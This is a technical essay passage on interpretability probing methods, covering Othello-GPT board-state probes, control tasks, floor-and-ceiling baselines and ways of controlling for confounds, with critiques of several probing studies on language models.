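A learning curve would settle whether the gap comes from sampling error. One could train both probes on, say, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million games, using the same discs for both each time. If sampling error is the cause, the gap should shrink towards zero as the number of games grows. One could also keep the number of discs fixed and add empty squares a few at a time, to see whether they improve accuracy on colour.

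The four centre squares provide a simpler control. They are never empty, so restricting the training data to occupied squares removes no examples of them, and empty examples can't give either probe an advantage there. If the difference probe still does better on these squares, the cause must be how the probes were fitted or scored.

### When the softmax model is wrong

If the true log odds are not linear, the two probes can differ even with unlimited data, because they converge to different approximations. Hausman and McFadden found a large effect of this kind in data on 1,408 households that had an electric clothes dryer, a gas dryer or none. When they dropped the households without a dryer, the coefficient for operating cost almost tripled, while that for purchase cost stayed the same. The discount rate implied by the households' choices fell from about 120% a year to about 40%.

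They turned the comparison into a test that divides the squared differences between the two sets of coefficients by the variation expected from sampling. The dryer data gave a value of 20.9. If the model is correct, values above about 16.8 occur less than 1% of the time. Applied to the probes, the test would show whether $w_T - w_M$ and the direct probe's weights differ by more than expected from chance.

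Statistical Horizons, a statistics training company, advises against this test and quotes Cheng and Long, who concluded from simulations that tests of this type are "unsatisfactory for applied work". The test would also be hard to apply to Othello because positions from the same game are not independent. With a small game-playing network, one can avoid the formula by refitting both probes 20 times on fresh games and measuring how much the weights vary. If the two sets of weights still differ consistently, the softmax model is wrong somewhere, though this would not show which probe reads colour better.

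### Penalties and stopping

The same training settings can affect the two probes differently. Suppose training adds $\lambda$ times the sum of the weight vectors' squared lengths to the average loss, and let $s$ be the colour direction. A probe with separate outputs for "theirs" and "mine" can split $s$ into $s/2$ and $-s/2$, which halves the penalty compared with using $s$ as a single weight vector. In the three-way probe, the colour loss also counts for only about half as much, because half of the squares are empty.

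| Probe | Penalty on $s$ | Weight of the colour loss | Penalty relative to the colour loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, one output | $\lambda\lVert s\rVert^2$ | 1 | $\lambda\lVert s\rVert^2$ |
| Direct, two outputs | $\lambda\lVert s\rVert^2/2$ | 1 | $\lambda\lVert s\rVert^2/2$ |
| Three-way | $\lambda\lVert s\rVert^2/2$ | 1/2 | $\lambda\lVert s\rVert^2$ |

The binary probes in the replication had two outputs, so a shared penalty would have restrained the direct probe only half as much as the three-way one. Whether this helps or hurts depends on how much data there is. Choosing the penalty separately for each probe on held-out games fixes the problem.

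Stopping matters most when a linear probe can classify every training example correctly. The loss then has no minimum at any finite weights, because doubling weights that classify every example correctly always lowers it. Training still turns the weights towards the max-margin direction, but Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that it does so very slowly. After $t$ steps, the loss has fallen roughly in proportion to $1/t$, while the distance from that direction has typically fallen only as $1/\ln t$. Halving the distance that remains after 1,000 steps takes about a million steps in total.

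The colour data for most squares are probably not separable, because the error rate is near 1% over many games. If so, a finite best probe exists, but training can still be slow because examples that the probe already classifies confidently contribute very little to each step. Soudry and colleagues also point out that adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which are common in work on Othello probes, can lead to a different direction from plain gradient descent. Chawla and colleagues, for example, train with Adam for at most 10 epochs (passes through the data) and stop early if accuracy on held-out games has not improved for five. Under a rule like this, a three-way probe and a direct probe could stop at different points, because accuracy on empty squares counts only for the three-way probe.

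One can check whether the direct probe had converged by training it until its loss stops falling, or by restarting it from the difference probe's weights. From those weights, full training without a penalty can only lower the colour loss on the training data. If accuracy doesn't drop below the difference probe's, the original direct probe had not finished training.

Another control would be to train separate weights for emptiness and colour in the same run, on the same batches and for the same number of steps as the three-way probe. Empty squares would then have no influence on the colour weights. If this probe matched the difference probe, the gap would come from the training schedule rather than from the effect of empty squares on the weights.

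Some evidence suggests that the training method matters little once probes have converged. Lee and colleagues also compared their parameter-sharing probes with ordinary three-way probes. When the shared vectors were large enough not to restrict the result, the two methods found almost the same directions for every square and state. However, both methods used the same three-way task, so the comparison does not test the effect of dropping empty squares.

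### Scoring the probes on the same discs

A difference in the test data could also produce the gap, and the reported figures give some reason to check. If the three-way probe classified all empty squares correctly and confused "theirs" with "mine" on 0.9% of the occupied squares, which make up half the total, its overall accuracy would be about 99.5%, and "over 98%" would be a surprisingly low way to report that. The three-way figure averages over all positions except the second-to-last, and the 99.1% may come from a different range of positions or a later training run.

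A fair comparison uses the same games, positions, layer and discs for both probes, and treats the cut-off the same way. The constant $b_T - b_M$ is part of the difference probe, and two probes with identical directions can differ in accuracy if one has a badly placed cut-off. Scoring "theirs" and "mine" separately would reveal this, because moving the cut-off makes one more accurate and the other less so. In the replication, separate probes for the individual states already did about five percentage points better on "theirs" than on "mine", probably because the disc just played and the discs it captured are always "theirs".

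Errors also cluster within games, so one should estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole games. With 1,000 test games, there would be more than half a million discs to classify, and treating them as independent would give a standard error of only about 0.01 percentage points. The true uncertainty is larger, so a small gap between the probes' accuracies might be due to chance.

Once the scoring is fixed, one could test the author's suggestion by grouping discs by how many empty neighbours they have. If the difference probe learned to use that cue better, its advantage should be largest for discs that could not have been flipped and disappear for discs with no empty neighbours. The number of empty neighbours is only a rough guide to whether all four lines are closed, which is what matters. Empty neighbours are also more common early in the game, when the board is easier to read, so the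 groups should contain discs from the same move numbers.

### What the gap says about isolating colour

The author kept the difference probe for the rest of the analysis because it was more accurate. That is reasonable for reading the board, but it doesn't show that this probe isolates colour better. Its higher accuracy may come from putting more weight on neighbouring colours that correlate with the target, or from cancelling unrelated disturbances more successfully, as a suppressor does.

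Training on occupied squares also doesn't make a probe isolate colour. The colours of neighbouring discs are still correlated, so the direct probe can lower its training loss by using the neighbours' colours, just as the difference probe can.

Singh and colleagues provide evidence that linear probes for the same square must read its state from nearly the same directions. They took Othello-GPT's activations after layer 5, removed the two directions that separate a square's three states, and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell to 33%, which they take to mean that the network holds no second linear copy of the board. Unless they gave the three states equal weight, that figure is oddly low, because always answering "empty" would be right about half the time. Even if their conclusion is right, the directions they removed could include a contribution from neighbouring squares.

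To see whether the choice between the two probes matters, one could first correlate their scores across occupied squares, separately for "theirs" and "mine" discs. This correlation is more informative than the angle between the probes' weights, which low-variance directions can distort. If the scores are almost perfectly correlated within each colour, the probes respond to neighbours in nearly the same way, and the gap in accuracy comes mostly from the cut-off or a few borderline discs. Otherwise, the probe that better isolates its target is the one whose score changes less when a neighbour's colour changes but the disc itself does not, even if that probe is less accurate.

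## Comparing the probe with what simpler information predicts

The direct probe and the difference probe read the same activations, so comparing them can't show how much of either score depends on what the network has computed. Measuring that dependence requires a baseline that lacks something the probe has, such as the network's training or any information about how the discs flipped. If the probe outscores the baseline, that rules out only the explanations under which the baseline would have scored just as well.

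### Random labels and untrained networks

An early worry about probes was that they learn the task themselves. With enough parameters and data, a probe can work out parts of speech from any activation that preserves the words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and keeping that tag the same in every sentence. Nothing about English predicts these tags, so a probe can only do well by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task.

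For the first layer of ELMo, an older language model, the results in per cent were:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe is 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one, but it is also much better at memorising, which could explain the gain. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps with both the linguistic task and the control task.

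Another check is to train a probe on an untrained network, which has the same architecture and receives the same inputs but has random weights. Anything the probe reads from this network comes from the input or from the probe's own learning. This baseline is unreliable for Othello-GPT, because the accuracy Li and colleagues report for an untrained copy is about twice what Nanda and colleagues report. The linear black/white probe on the trained network is more accurate than either baseline, although it does little more than recognise empty squares.

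A probe can pass both checks and still read a neighbouring square. Suppose a network computes the colour of the disc on D3 but not the one on C3, and the two discs match 80% of the time. A probe trained to predict C3's colour can then reach 80% accuracy by reading D3. If the same kind of probe gets 55% on an untrained copy of the network and 50% on random labels, the original probe beats both baselines by at least 25 points. Because both checks compare only accuracies, they also miss the error in the earlier probe, which gave D3 half the weight of C3 and still classified every disc correctly.

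Low selectivity doesn't prove there is a problem, either. Suppose we give each of the 60 possible moves in Othello-GPT a random label and, as a control task, train the probe to predict the label of the latest move. If the activation clearly identifies that move, a linear probe with 512 inputs could fit any such labelling, so selectivity would be near zero even for a probe that reads the target square perfectly.

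### The objection to control tasks

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues object to how Hewitt and Liang constructed the control task. The task gives each word a single tag regardless of context, whereas an English word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. Because the tags are random, the best possible solution is a lookup table that guesses the most common tag for unfamiliar words. Choosing probes for their selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language.

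They also question the distinction between a probe that reads a property and one that learns the task. Let $T$ be the target, $S$ the input and $R$ the activations that the network computes from it. Processing can't add information about the target, so

$$I(T;R) \le I(T;S),$$

and the two sides are equal if different inputs always produce different activations. In Othello, the list of moves determines the whole board. Any layer that preserves the list contains all the information about every square, even if the network is untrained, and a perfect probe would score 100% on it. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to measure information should use the most accurate probe available, however complex it is.

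They keep the idea of a baseline but replace random labels with a control function $c$, which discards part of the activation's information. For example, $c$ might keep only the identity of the current word. The gain is the uncertainty about $T$ that the discarded part would have removed:

$$G = H(T \mid c(R)) - H(T \mid R).$$

They estimated the gain for multilingual BERT, a language model. The control was fastText vectors, which represent each word without its context. On parts of speech, BERT had a positive gain in only five of eleven languages. The largest was 8.8% of the total uncertainty, in Korean, and in Turkish the estimate was −4.2%. The true gain can't be negative, because discarding information never helps the best possible probe. The negative estimates arise because a probe trained on limited data can fall further short of the best possible one with BERT's representations than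 with fastText vectors.

In practice, a probe measures how easily a particular kind of classifier can extract a variable, not just whether the information is there. Pimentel and colleagues accept that ease of extraction may be the more useful thing to study, but say that nobody has defined it well. For Othello-GPT, it is the only interesting question, since the list of moves already determines the board state.

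### Adding the activation to the baseline inputs

Comparing a probe on the activation with a separate probe on the baseline inputs can be misleading, because the activation may have lost some of what the baseline knows. Hewitt, Ethayarajh, Liang and Manning addressed this in 2021 with conditional probing, which *How High Is 0.6?* describes and compares with its own method. One trains a probe on the baseline inputs $B$ and another on $B$ together with the activation $H$. The gain is

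$$I_{\mathcal V}(H \to T \mid B) = H_{\mathcal V}(T \mid B) - H_{\mathcal V}(T \mid B, H),$$

where $H_{\mathcal V}$ is the lowest average log loss that a probe of the chosen type can reach. If the target is a number and the probe minimises squared error, the gain divided by the target's variance becomes $R^2_{B,H} - R^2_B$, where $R^2$ is the share of the variance that the probe predicts.

The earlier example in which $T$ and $N$ agree 90% of the time shows why the inputs should be combined. Suppose the activation contains only the noisy reading of $T$, which is right 84.1% of the time, and the baseline knows only $N$, which is right 90% of the time. A probe given both is right 93.0% of the time, so the activation adds three points to the baseline even though it is less accurate on its own.

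Hewitt and his co-authors used a language model's word embeddings, which don't yet reflect context, as the baseline. They found that deeper layers added more information than separate comparisons had suggested.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

A gain of three points may be small because the activation contains little extra information, or because there was little left to gain. *How High Is 0.6?* separates these cases by adding an upper reference point. The experimenter first declares some simple inputs $O$. The full input $I$ consists of $O$ and some further evidence $X$. The floor and the ceiling are the best $R^2$ that any predictor can reach from $O$ and from $I$:

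$$\rho_O^2 = 1 - \frac{E[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}, \qquad \rho_I^2 = 1 - \frac{E[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid I)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}.$$

The headroom is $\Delta = \rho_I^2 - \rho_O^2$, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

$$U = \frac{R_H^2 - \rho_O^2}{\rho_I^2 - \rho_O^2}.$$

A probe no better than the floor has $U \le 0$, and one that reaches the ceiling has $U = 1$. For categorical targets, accuracy replaces $R^2$.

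Suppose the target depends on $O$ and on a hidden variable $Z$ that the network has to infer from $X$. Let $L(O)$ be the most that $T$ can change per unit of $Z$, and $M$ the most it can change over the whole range of $Z$. The headroom then obeys two bounds:

$$\Delta \le \frac{E[L(O)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(Z \mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}, \qquad \Delta \le \frac{M^2\, I(X;Z \mid O)}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(T)}.$$

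When the target hardly depends on $Z$, the bound on the left is small and the floor is close to the ceiling. Othello's corners are an extreme case. A corner disc never flips, so its colour is always that of the player who placed it. This leaves no headroom, so a probe that predicts a corner disc's colour perfectly is no evidence that the network computes flips.

When $X$ contains little information about $Z$, the bound on the right is small and the ceiling falls towards the floor. This can't happen in Othello if the network receives every move, but it could if some moves were missing.

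*How High Is 0.6?* tests the method on small transformers that combine the results of 32 simulated studies. Each study reports an estimate $x_i$ of the same effect and its sampling variance $\sigma_i^2$. The true effects also differ between studies, with a variance $\tau^2$ that is not given to the transformer. The target is $\log \sum_i 1/(\sigma_i^2 + \tau^2)$, which measures the total information in the studies. The floor uses only the sampling variances, and the ceiling also uses the estimates. Both can be calculated exactly because the data are simulated.

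When the test data changed so that sampling noise dominated, the probe's $R^2$ on the largest transformer fell from 0.64 to 0.40 and the transformer's prediction error rose twelvefold. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe recovered about the same share of the headroom as before. Without the ceiling, these changes and the fall in the gain from conditional probing, from 0.58 to 0.31, would have misleadingly suggested that the representation was damaged.

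On the new data, however, the transformer's error rose from 1.03 to 2.08 times that of an ideal estimator that knows $\tau^2$. Some of this increase was unavoidable because the transformer had to infer $\tau^2$ from noisier data, but it may also have used the information it had less well.

The same calculation for other systems gives:

| System and target | Floor | Ceiling | Probe | Share of headroom |
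|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, original studies | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Transformer, noisier studies | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| scGPT, variability of genes, blood cells from one donor | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| scGPT, blood cells from several donors | 0.13 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| scGPT, breast tumour cells | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| TabPFN, energy of a molecule's highest occupied orbital | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
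| Recorded brain activity, force on a moving hand | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

scGPT is a model trained on gene activity in single cells, and its floor comes from how thoroughly each cell was measured. In blood cells from one donor, the floor alone is higher than the probe's score in blood cells from several donors, yet the two shares of the headroom are similar. TabPFN is a model for tables of data. Its probe score of 0.56 is closer to the ceiling than it looks, because the full description of the molecule only allows 0.63. For the brain recordings, the ceiling is only a reference point, since neurons may have information that the experimenters did not measure.

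### An Othello floor that never flips a disc

For Othello, *How High Is 0.6?* uses three floors. The first uses only the position of the square and the move number. The second adds the square's distance from the latest move, and whether one of the last four moves was on the square and who made it. The third adds whether anyone has ever played on the square, who did and how long ago. None of them simulates flips. The ceiling is exactly 1 because the moves determine the board.

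The floors and probes used 1,000 random games. Each floor is the accuracy of the best of several classifiers, usually one built from decision trees. The columns for the probes show the share of the headroom that each recovers:

| Richest input to the floor | Floor, black/white | Linear probe (0.74) | Non-linear probe (0.89) | Floor, mine/theirs | Linear probe (0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position and move number | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
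| Recent moves | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Who placed the disc | 0.80 | −0.30 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

The linear black/white probe seems to close a third of the gap between baseline and perfect accuracy when the baseline doesn't use who placed each disc. But the probe is less accurate than a baseline that uses this information, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network computes flips. The linear mine/theirs probe closes at least 92% of the gap to perfect accuracy for every baseline.

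The gap is easier to see on occupied squares alone. There, the baseline that uses the most information is right about 64% of the time for black/white and 65% for mine/theirs. If the linear probes make no mistakes on empty squares, which are about 46% of the total, they classify about 53% of discs correctly for black/white and 97% for mine/theirs.

The 45% for the non-linear black/white probe probably reflects the amount of training data more than the network. Each probe had only about 4,700 positions to learn from. With much more data, the non-linear probe of Nanda and colleagues reached 98.7% accuracy, which would be about 93% of the headroom above the same floor. The linear black/white probe has the same accuracy in both studies, so more data would not improve it.

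A separate comparison allows only linear classifiers, for the floor as well as for the probe. The floors are then 0.762 for black/white and 0.803 for mine/theirs. These are not the floors behind the shares in the table above, and the linear black/white probe misses 0.762 by less than two points. This comparison also includes conditional probing, with a separate classifier for each square:

| Inputs to a linear classifier | Black/white | Mine/theirs |
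|---|---|---|
| Who placed the disc, and the simpler inputs | 0.768 | 0.808 |
| Activation | 0.745 | 0.986 |
| Both | 0.767 | 0.989 |
| Gain from adding the activation | −0.001 | 0.180 |

The activation adds nothing to a linear reading of black/white and 18 points to a linear reading of mine/theirs.

The linear floor is probably lower for black/white because the inputs record whether the player about to move or the opponent placed the disc. Converting this to black or white requires multiplying it by whose turn it is, which a linear model cannot do. The linear black/white probe fails for the same reason. Decision trees can combine the two inputs, which would explain why the 0.80 floor is higher.

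### Places, truth and users

For language models, *How High Is 0.6?* computes floors from short sequences of letters and words in the text, without using any language model. Together these sequences almost determine the text, so a classifier that uses them has nearly all the information in it. But the classifier lacks knowledge of the world, and can recognise the letters of "Paris" without having learned where Paris is. The headroom therefore includes whatever the language model learned in training. The true ceiling is unknown, so the calculation sets it to 1, which can only lower a positive share.

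Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) had trained linear probes on Llama-2 to read the coordinates of places and the dates of people, works and news headlines from their names. Against the floor, the two model sizes do as follows:

| Target | Floor ($R^2$) | Probe, 7B / 70B | Share of headroom, 7B / 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.70 / 0.77 |
| Places in the US | 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.63 / 0.75 |
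| Places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −0.17 / 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 / 0.83 | 0.46 / 0.58 |
| Films, songs and books | 0.16 | 0.79 / 0.89 | 0.75 / 0.86 |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.75 | 0.21 / 0.54 |

The spelling of a place's name predicts a surprising amount about where in the world it is. Probes do much better than spelling worldwide, but not in New York City, where names can include a borough or a street number. The larger model's probe scores 0.36 there, which is within the margin of error for spelling alone (0.29 to 0.37). It may score higher than the smaller model's probe because the larger model has a map of the city, or only because that model encodes the clues in the names better.

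The results for Marks and Tegmark's truth probes depend on whether a probe is tested on the same dataset it was trained on. Wording alone is enough to identify true statements of the form "x is larger than y" with 99% accuracy, so the accuracy of a probe trained and tested on those statements is very weak evidence that it has isolated a feature. On most other datasets, using wording alone gives close to 50% accuracy.

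Testing on a different dataset is more informative because many cues in the wording no longer help. A wording classifier trained on the two sets of number comparisons gets 49% on statements about Spanish words, while the probes get 97%. One trained on statements about cities and their negations gets 50% on negated statements about Spanish words, while probes on the two models tested get 96% and 99%.

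Sometimes a cue has the opposite meaning in the test statements. The wording classifier trained on "larger than" statements gets every "smaller than" statement wrong. The 13B model's probe gets 7% right, so it behaves almost like the wording classifier. The 70B model's probe gets 55% right. Zero accuracy is not a sensible floor, so this report gives no share of headroom for these cases.

Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat's activations. The probes were 94–98% accurate, but a classifier given only the words of the conversation reached 92–98%. With so little room above the floor, small differences in accuracy change $U$ a lot. For example, a second kind of probe for age scored 96% against a floor of 98%, which gives $U = -0.78$.

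GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat itself had written the conversations while playing users with these attributes, so the text was meant to reveal those attributes. Some of the clues were specific to one model's style. When the wording classifier was trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on Llama-2-Chat's, its accuracy dropped to 76–90%. The probe results therefore can't establish whether Llama-2-Chat represents its user.

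### A rule that knows only the length

Sometimes the simple information is a single number. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tried to find the step at which a language model's reasoning on a maths problem goes irreparably wrong. They divided each attempt into steps, restarted the model from many of them and counted how often it still reached the right answer. They defined the failing step as the first from which the success rate stays at 10% or below for the rest of the attempt.

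Such steps tend to come late, typically about 70–75% of the way through. The baseline therefore ignores the text and predicts

$$t = \mathrm{round}\bigl(f\,(L-1)\bigr)$$

for an attempt with $L$ steps, where $f$ is a constant fitted on other problems. A prediction counts as correct if it is within two steps of the failing step.

On 2,289 failed attempts by Qwen3-4B, the rule was right 46.9% of the time. Subhnil and colleagues trained a small transformer to find the failing step from the activations of the whole attempt. It averaged 46.3% and did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. For the 8B model, they tested a different probe, trained to predict the success rates. It scored 42.9%, compared with 50.3% for the rule.

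Although the probe and the length rule were equally accurate, one was right and the other wrong on about a third of the attempts, with each being the correct one about equally often. This suggests that the probe had not merely learned the rule. Averaging five probes from separate runs also gave an accuracy 2.6 points higher than the rule's under one of two training settings, with an interval from 0.2 to 5.0. The activations thus seem to contain useful information beyond length, but not enough for a single probe to be more accurate than the rule.

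Two flaws may have worsened the probes' performance. A processing error meant that many activations came from slightly too early in the text, and the labels are noisy because they rely on only 4 to 16 restarts per step. Subhnil and colleagues think the noisy labels matter more.

They also probed for whether the final answer was correct. The probe's AUROC was 0.81 for both models, compared with 0.78 and 0.77 for a classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as the number of sentences and how often the model backtracks. The probe's advantage was smaller than the 0.05 they had required in advance. But adding its score to the eleven features raised the AUROC by 0.034–0.041, so the score contains some information that those features miss.

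### Cues that the floor leaves out

A floor can only rule out the cues it includes. The Othello floors use no information about neighbouring squares. They leave out which ones are empty, which would show when a disc can't have flipped, and who placed the discs on the others. *How High Is 0.6?* acknowledges that a floor with approximate rules for flips would be higher. If such a floor reached 0.95, the mine/theirs probe would recover 72% of the headroom, and at 0.98 it would recover only 30%.

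In the truth datasets, the missing cue is the probability a language model assigns to the text. This probability correlates strongly with truth for statements about Spanish words, where the probes trained on number comparisons recover 94% of the headroom above the wording floor. Those probes might be detecting probability, but probability can't explain the results on negated statements about Spanish words, where true statements tend to be less probable than false ones.

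One could add such a cue by including another language model's probabilities. To detect whether a model was trained on a benchmark's questions, Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, uses a probe to try to separate those questions from similar ones that were not in the model's training data. The baseline for this task uses the text, the model's initial embeddings and the other model's probabilities.

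However, adding more cues to the baseline can make the comparison misleading. Braun simulated activations without any memorisation, so the probe and the baseline could use only superficial differences between the questions. A test with an intended false-alarm rate of 5% had an actual rate of 3% when the baseline had 96 features, 53% when it had 400 and 99% when it had 1,200. The larger baselines were harder to fit with only a few hundred questions, and their accuracy fell from 65% to 57%, so the probe beat them even though it had no extra information.

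The Othello floors use few inputs and hundreds of thousands of examples, so this should affect them little. The wording floors for truth are more susceptible because they use many features and often small datasets, which may partly explain why some of them are close to 50%.

Braun avoids the problem by testing how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer, which cancels the baseline. That comparison needs its own correction, because superficial differences can also become easier or harder to read in deeper layers. In real models, the correction was noisier than the test. Accounting for this noise raised the p-value of the only significant result from $0.0075$ to $0.0745$.

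Even a floor that includes exactly the right nuisance variable does not test isolation. In the example where $T$ and $N$ agree 90% of the time, a floor based on the exact value of $N$ is 0.90, and the ceiling is 1.

| Probe | Accuracy | Share of headroom | Does the score change with $N$ when $T$ is fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy reading of $T$ alone | 84.1% | −0.59 | no |
| Best combination of that reading and $N$ | 93.0% | 0.30 | yes |
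| $T + 0.5N$, without noise | 100% | 1.00 | yes |

The only probe that isolates $T$ falls below the floor because it measures $T$ noisily. The combined probe exceeds the floor because it uses some information about $T$ in addition to $N$, even though flipping $N$ changes its score more than flipping $T$ does.

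## Balancing the data or subtracting the confound

Researchers can control for a nuisance variable directly instead of comparing the probe with a baseline. They can choose examples in which the variable doesn't help the probe, or remove it from the activations before training. Neuroscientists have used such controls for more than a decade and have found that they can make accuracy look too high or too low.

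### Four procedures

In the earlier example, the activation has entries $x_1 = T + n$ and $x_2 = N$, where $T$ and $N$ agree in 90% of examples. The confounded probe is right 93.0% of the time, and a probe that uses only $x_1$ is right 84.1% of the time.

Balancing gives every class of the target the same mix of nuisance values. Of 1,000 examples, about 450 have $T = N = +1$, 450 have $T = N = -1$, and 50 are in each of the two groups where $T$ and $N$ disagree. Balancing them means keeping the 100 examples that disagree and drawing 50 at random from each of the larger groups, which discards 800. In balanced data, $N$ doesn't predict $T$, and a probe trained on enough of these examples reaches 84.1% accuracy. Balancing only the test set doesn't fix the original probe, but it shows that the probe relies on $N$, because its accuracy drops to 72.1%.

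Balancing covers only the variables the experimenter thought of, and even those may have too many combinations to balance. In Othello, C3 has eight neighbours with three possible states each, which makes 6,561 combinations. Balancing each variable separately is not enough, because a disc's colour can be unrelated to mine/theirs and to whose turn it is, yet be fully determined by the two together. And if the network stores $T$ and $N$ along overlapping directions, the probe's score can still change with $N$ even when the data are perfectly balanced.

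One can also keep all the data and score the probe separately for each value of $N$. Among examples with $N = +1$, the nuisance variable adds the same constant to every score, so it doesn't affect how they rank. The AUROC within each group is 0.92 for both the confounded probe and the one that uses only $x_1$. Scoring within groups measures how well a probe detects the target apart from $N$, but it doesn't show which probe's score depends on $N$. Plain accuracy within a group is misleading, since always answering "$+1$" is right 90% of the time when $N = +1$.

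Residualising changes the activations instead of the selection of examples. One fits a regression that predicts each entry of the activation from $N$ and subtracts the prediction. For the earlier model $x = Tu + Nv + \varepsilon$, in which $T$ and $N$ have correlation $r$, this leaves

$$x - N(ru + v) = (T - rN)\,u + \varepsilon.$$

If $r = 0$, the subtraction removes $N$ completely, even when $u$ and $v$ overlap, so residualising on balanced data fixes a problem that balancing alone does not. If $r$ is not 0, the subtraction also removes the part of the target that $N$ predicts. In the example, $r$ is 0.8 and $x_1$ becomes $T - 0.8N + n$. The signal shrinks to $\pm 0.2$ where $T$ and $N$ agree and grows to $\pm 1.8$ where they disagree, so a probe is right only 61.8% of the time. Its score is uncorrelated with $N$ across the data, but it doesn't isolate $T$, because flipping $N$ with $T$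 fixed moves the score 0.8 times as far as flipping $T$ does, in the opposite direction.

The last procedure is a grouped split, which keeps all examples from the same game, document or model together in either the training set or the test set. A random split spreads them across both, so a probe can do well by recognising where an example came from.

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, describe a case that needs a grouped split. They fine-tuned 20 copies of Qwen3-8B, each to use one of five secret words without saying it. Linear probes identified the word from the activations almost perfectly, but examples from the same copies appeared in both the training and test sets. As Bersia and Gaintseva point out, the probes may therefore have learned to recognise the copies. Each word had four copies, so one could train on three and test on the fourth. A grouped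 split would not help against a confound that holds in every group, such as the tendency of neighbouring Othello discs to match.

### One benchmark for each type of reasoning

When $r = 1$, residualising leaves $(T - N)u$, which is 0 for every example. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, used a design of this kind to test whether the language model Qwen3-14B represents three types of reasoning differently: deduction (applying rules), induction (generalising from patterns) and abduction (finding the best explanation).

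They took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks. LogiQA 2.0 stood for deduction, the science questions of ARC-Challenge for induction, and αNLI, which asks which hypothesis best explains two observations, for abduction. The label of each question was simply its benchmark. A linear probe on the activation at the last token of the prompt was 100% accurate in cross-validation at layer 32 of 40. (Cross-validation splits the data into several parts, called folds, and tests on each fold a probe trained on the others.)

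Sahoo and colleagues then looked for confounds in four steps:

1. They trained a probe to name the benchmark. It also reached 100%, as it had to, because the two sets of labels are identical.
2. They trained a classifier on the number of answer options alone and report 33.3%. That seems too low. Only αNLI has two options, so this number should allow 66.7%: every αNLI question and half of the rest.
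3. They left out αNLI. The probe still separated the other two benchmarks almost perfectly, so the number of options is not the only difference it can use.
4. They predicted the activations from the benchmark, the number of options and the length of the model's answer, using ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights), and subtracted the predictions. A probe on the remainder was right about 33.5% of the time, for reasoning type and benchmark alike. Chance is 33.3%.

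They conclude that format explains the entire separation, but the fourth step can't support this. A regression that includes the benchmark can predict the average activation for each benchmark, so subtracting its predictions gives all three benchmarks practically the same average. Each type of reasoning comes from one benchmark, so the three types then have the same average too. When the averages are equal, the linear probe that minimises the training loss gives every entry zero weight and does no better than guessing.

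The result would have been much the same if Qwen3-14B had a perfect feature for each type of reasoning, so it shows that this design can't identify such features, but not whether the model has them. It also shows that the original 100% accuracy was not evidence for them, which was already clear from the identical labels.

Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that subtracting the benchmark may remove genuine signal along with format. They suggest a milder regression that uses only the number of options and the length of the answer, but have not run it. Even this would remove the average difference between abduction and the other two types, because only αNLI has two options. It would probably leave much of the difference between LogiQA and ARC, but those benchmarks also differ in topic and wording. Subtracting answer length is also questionable, because the model writes its answer after the activation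 that the probe reads. If the type of reasoning affects the length, the regression removes part of the effect under study. Comparing types of reasoning within a single benchmark, which they also propose, would avoid most of these problems.

Two further tests did not rely on the probes. The first compared the model's written reasoning with descriptions of the three types. The closest description matched the benchmark's label 42.5% of the time, which the paper interprets as evidence that the model uses a largely uniform strategy. With hundreds of answers, the excess over the 33.3% expected by chance is too large to be a fluke, though it could reflect topic as easily as reasoning.

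The second was a steering test, which changes the activations while the model is writing. Sahoo and colleagues added the direction from one type's average activation to another's and tested the model on at most 15 questions it had got wrong. With this direction added, the model got 40.0% right, compared with an average of 31.7% with random directions of the same size. Five of the 20 random directions did at least as well, so $p = (5+1)/(20+1) = 0.286$. They take this as confirmation that the direction has no functional link to reasoning, but with so few questions the test could only have detected a large effect.

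### When balancing raises accuracy

Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, tested balancing and residualising on a problem where the confound is easy to measure. They predicted gender from the brain scans of 122 women and 95 men while controlling for brain size. Brain size correlates with gender at about 0.6 and predicts gender on its own with a score of about 0.8, where chance is 0.5. Controlling for brain size should therefore lower performance, but not below chance.

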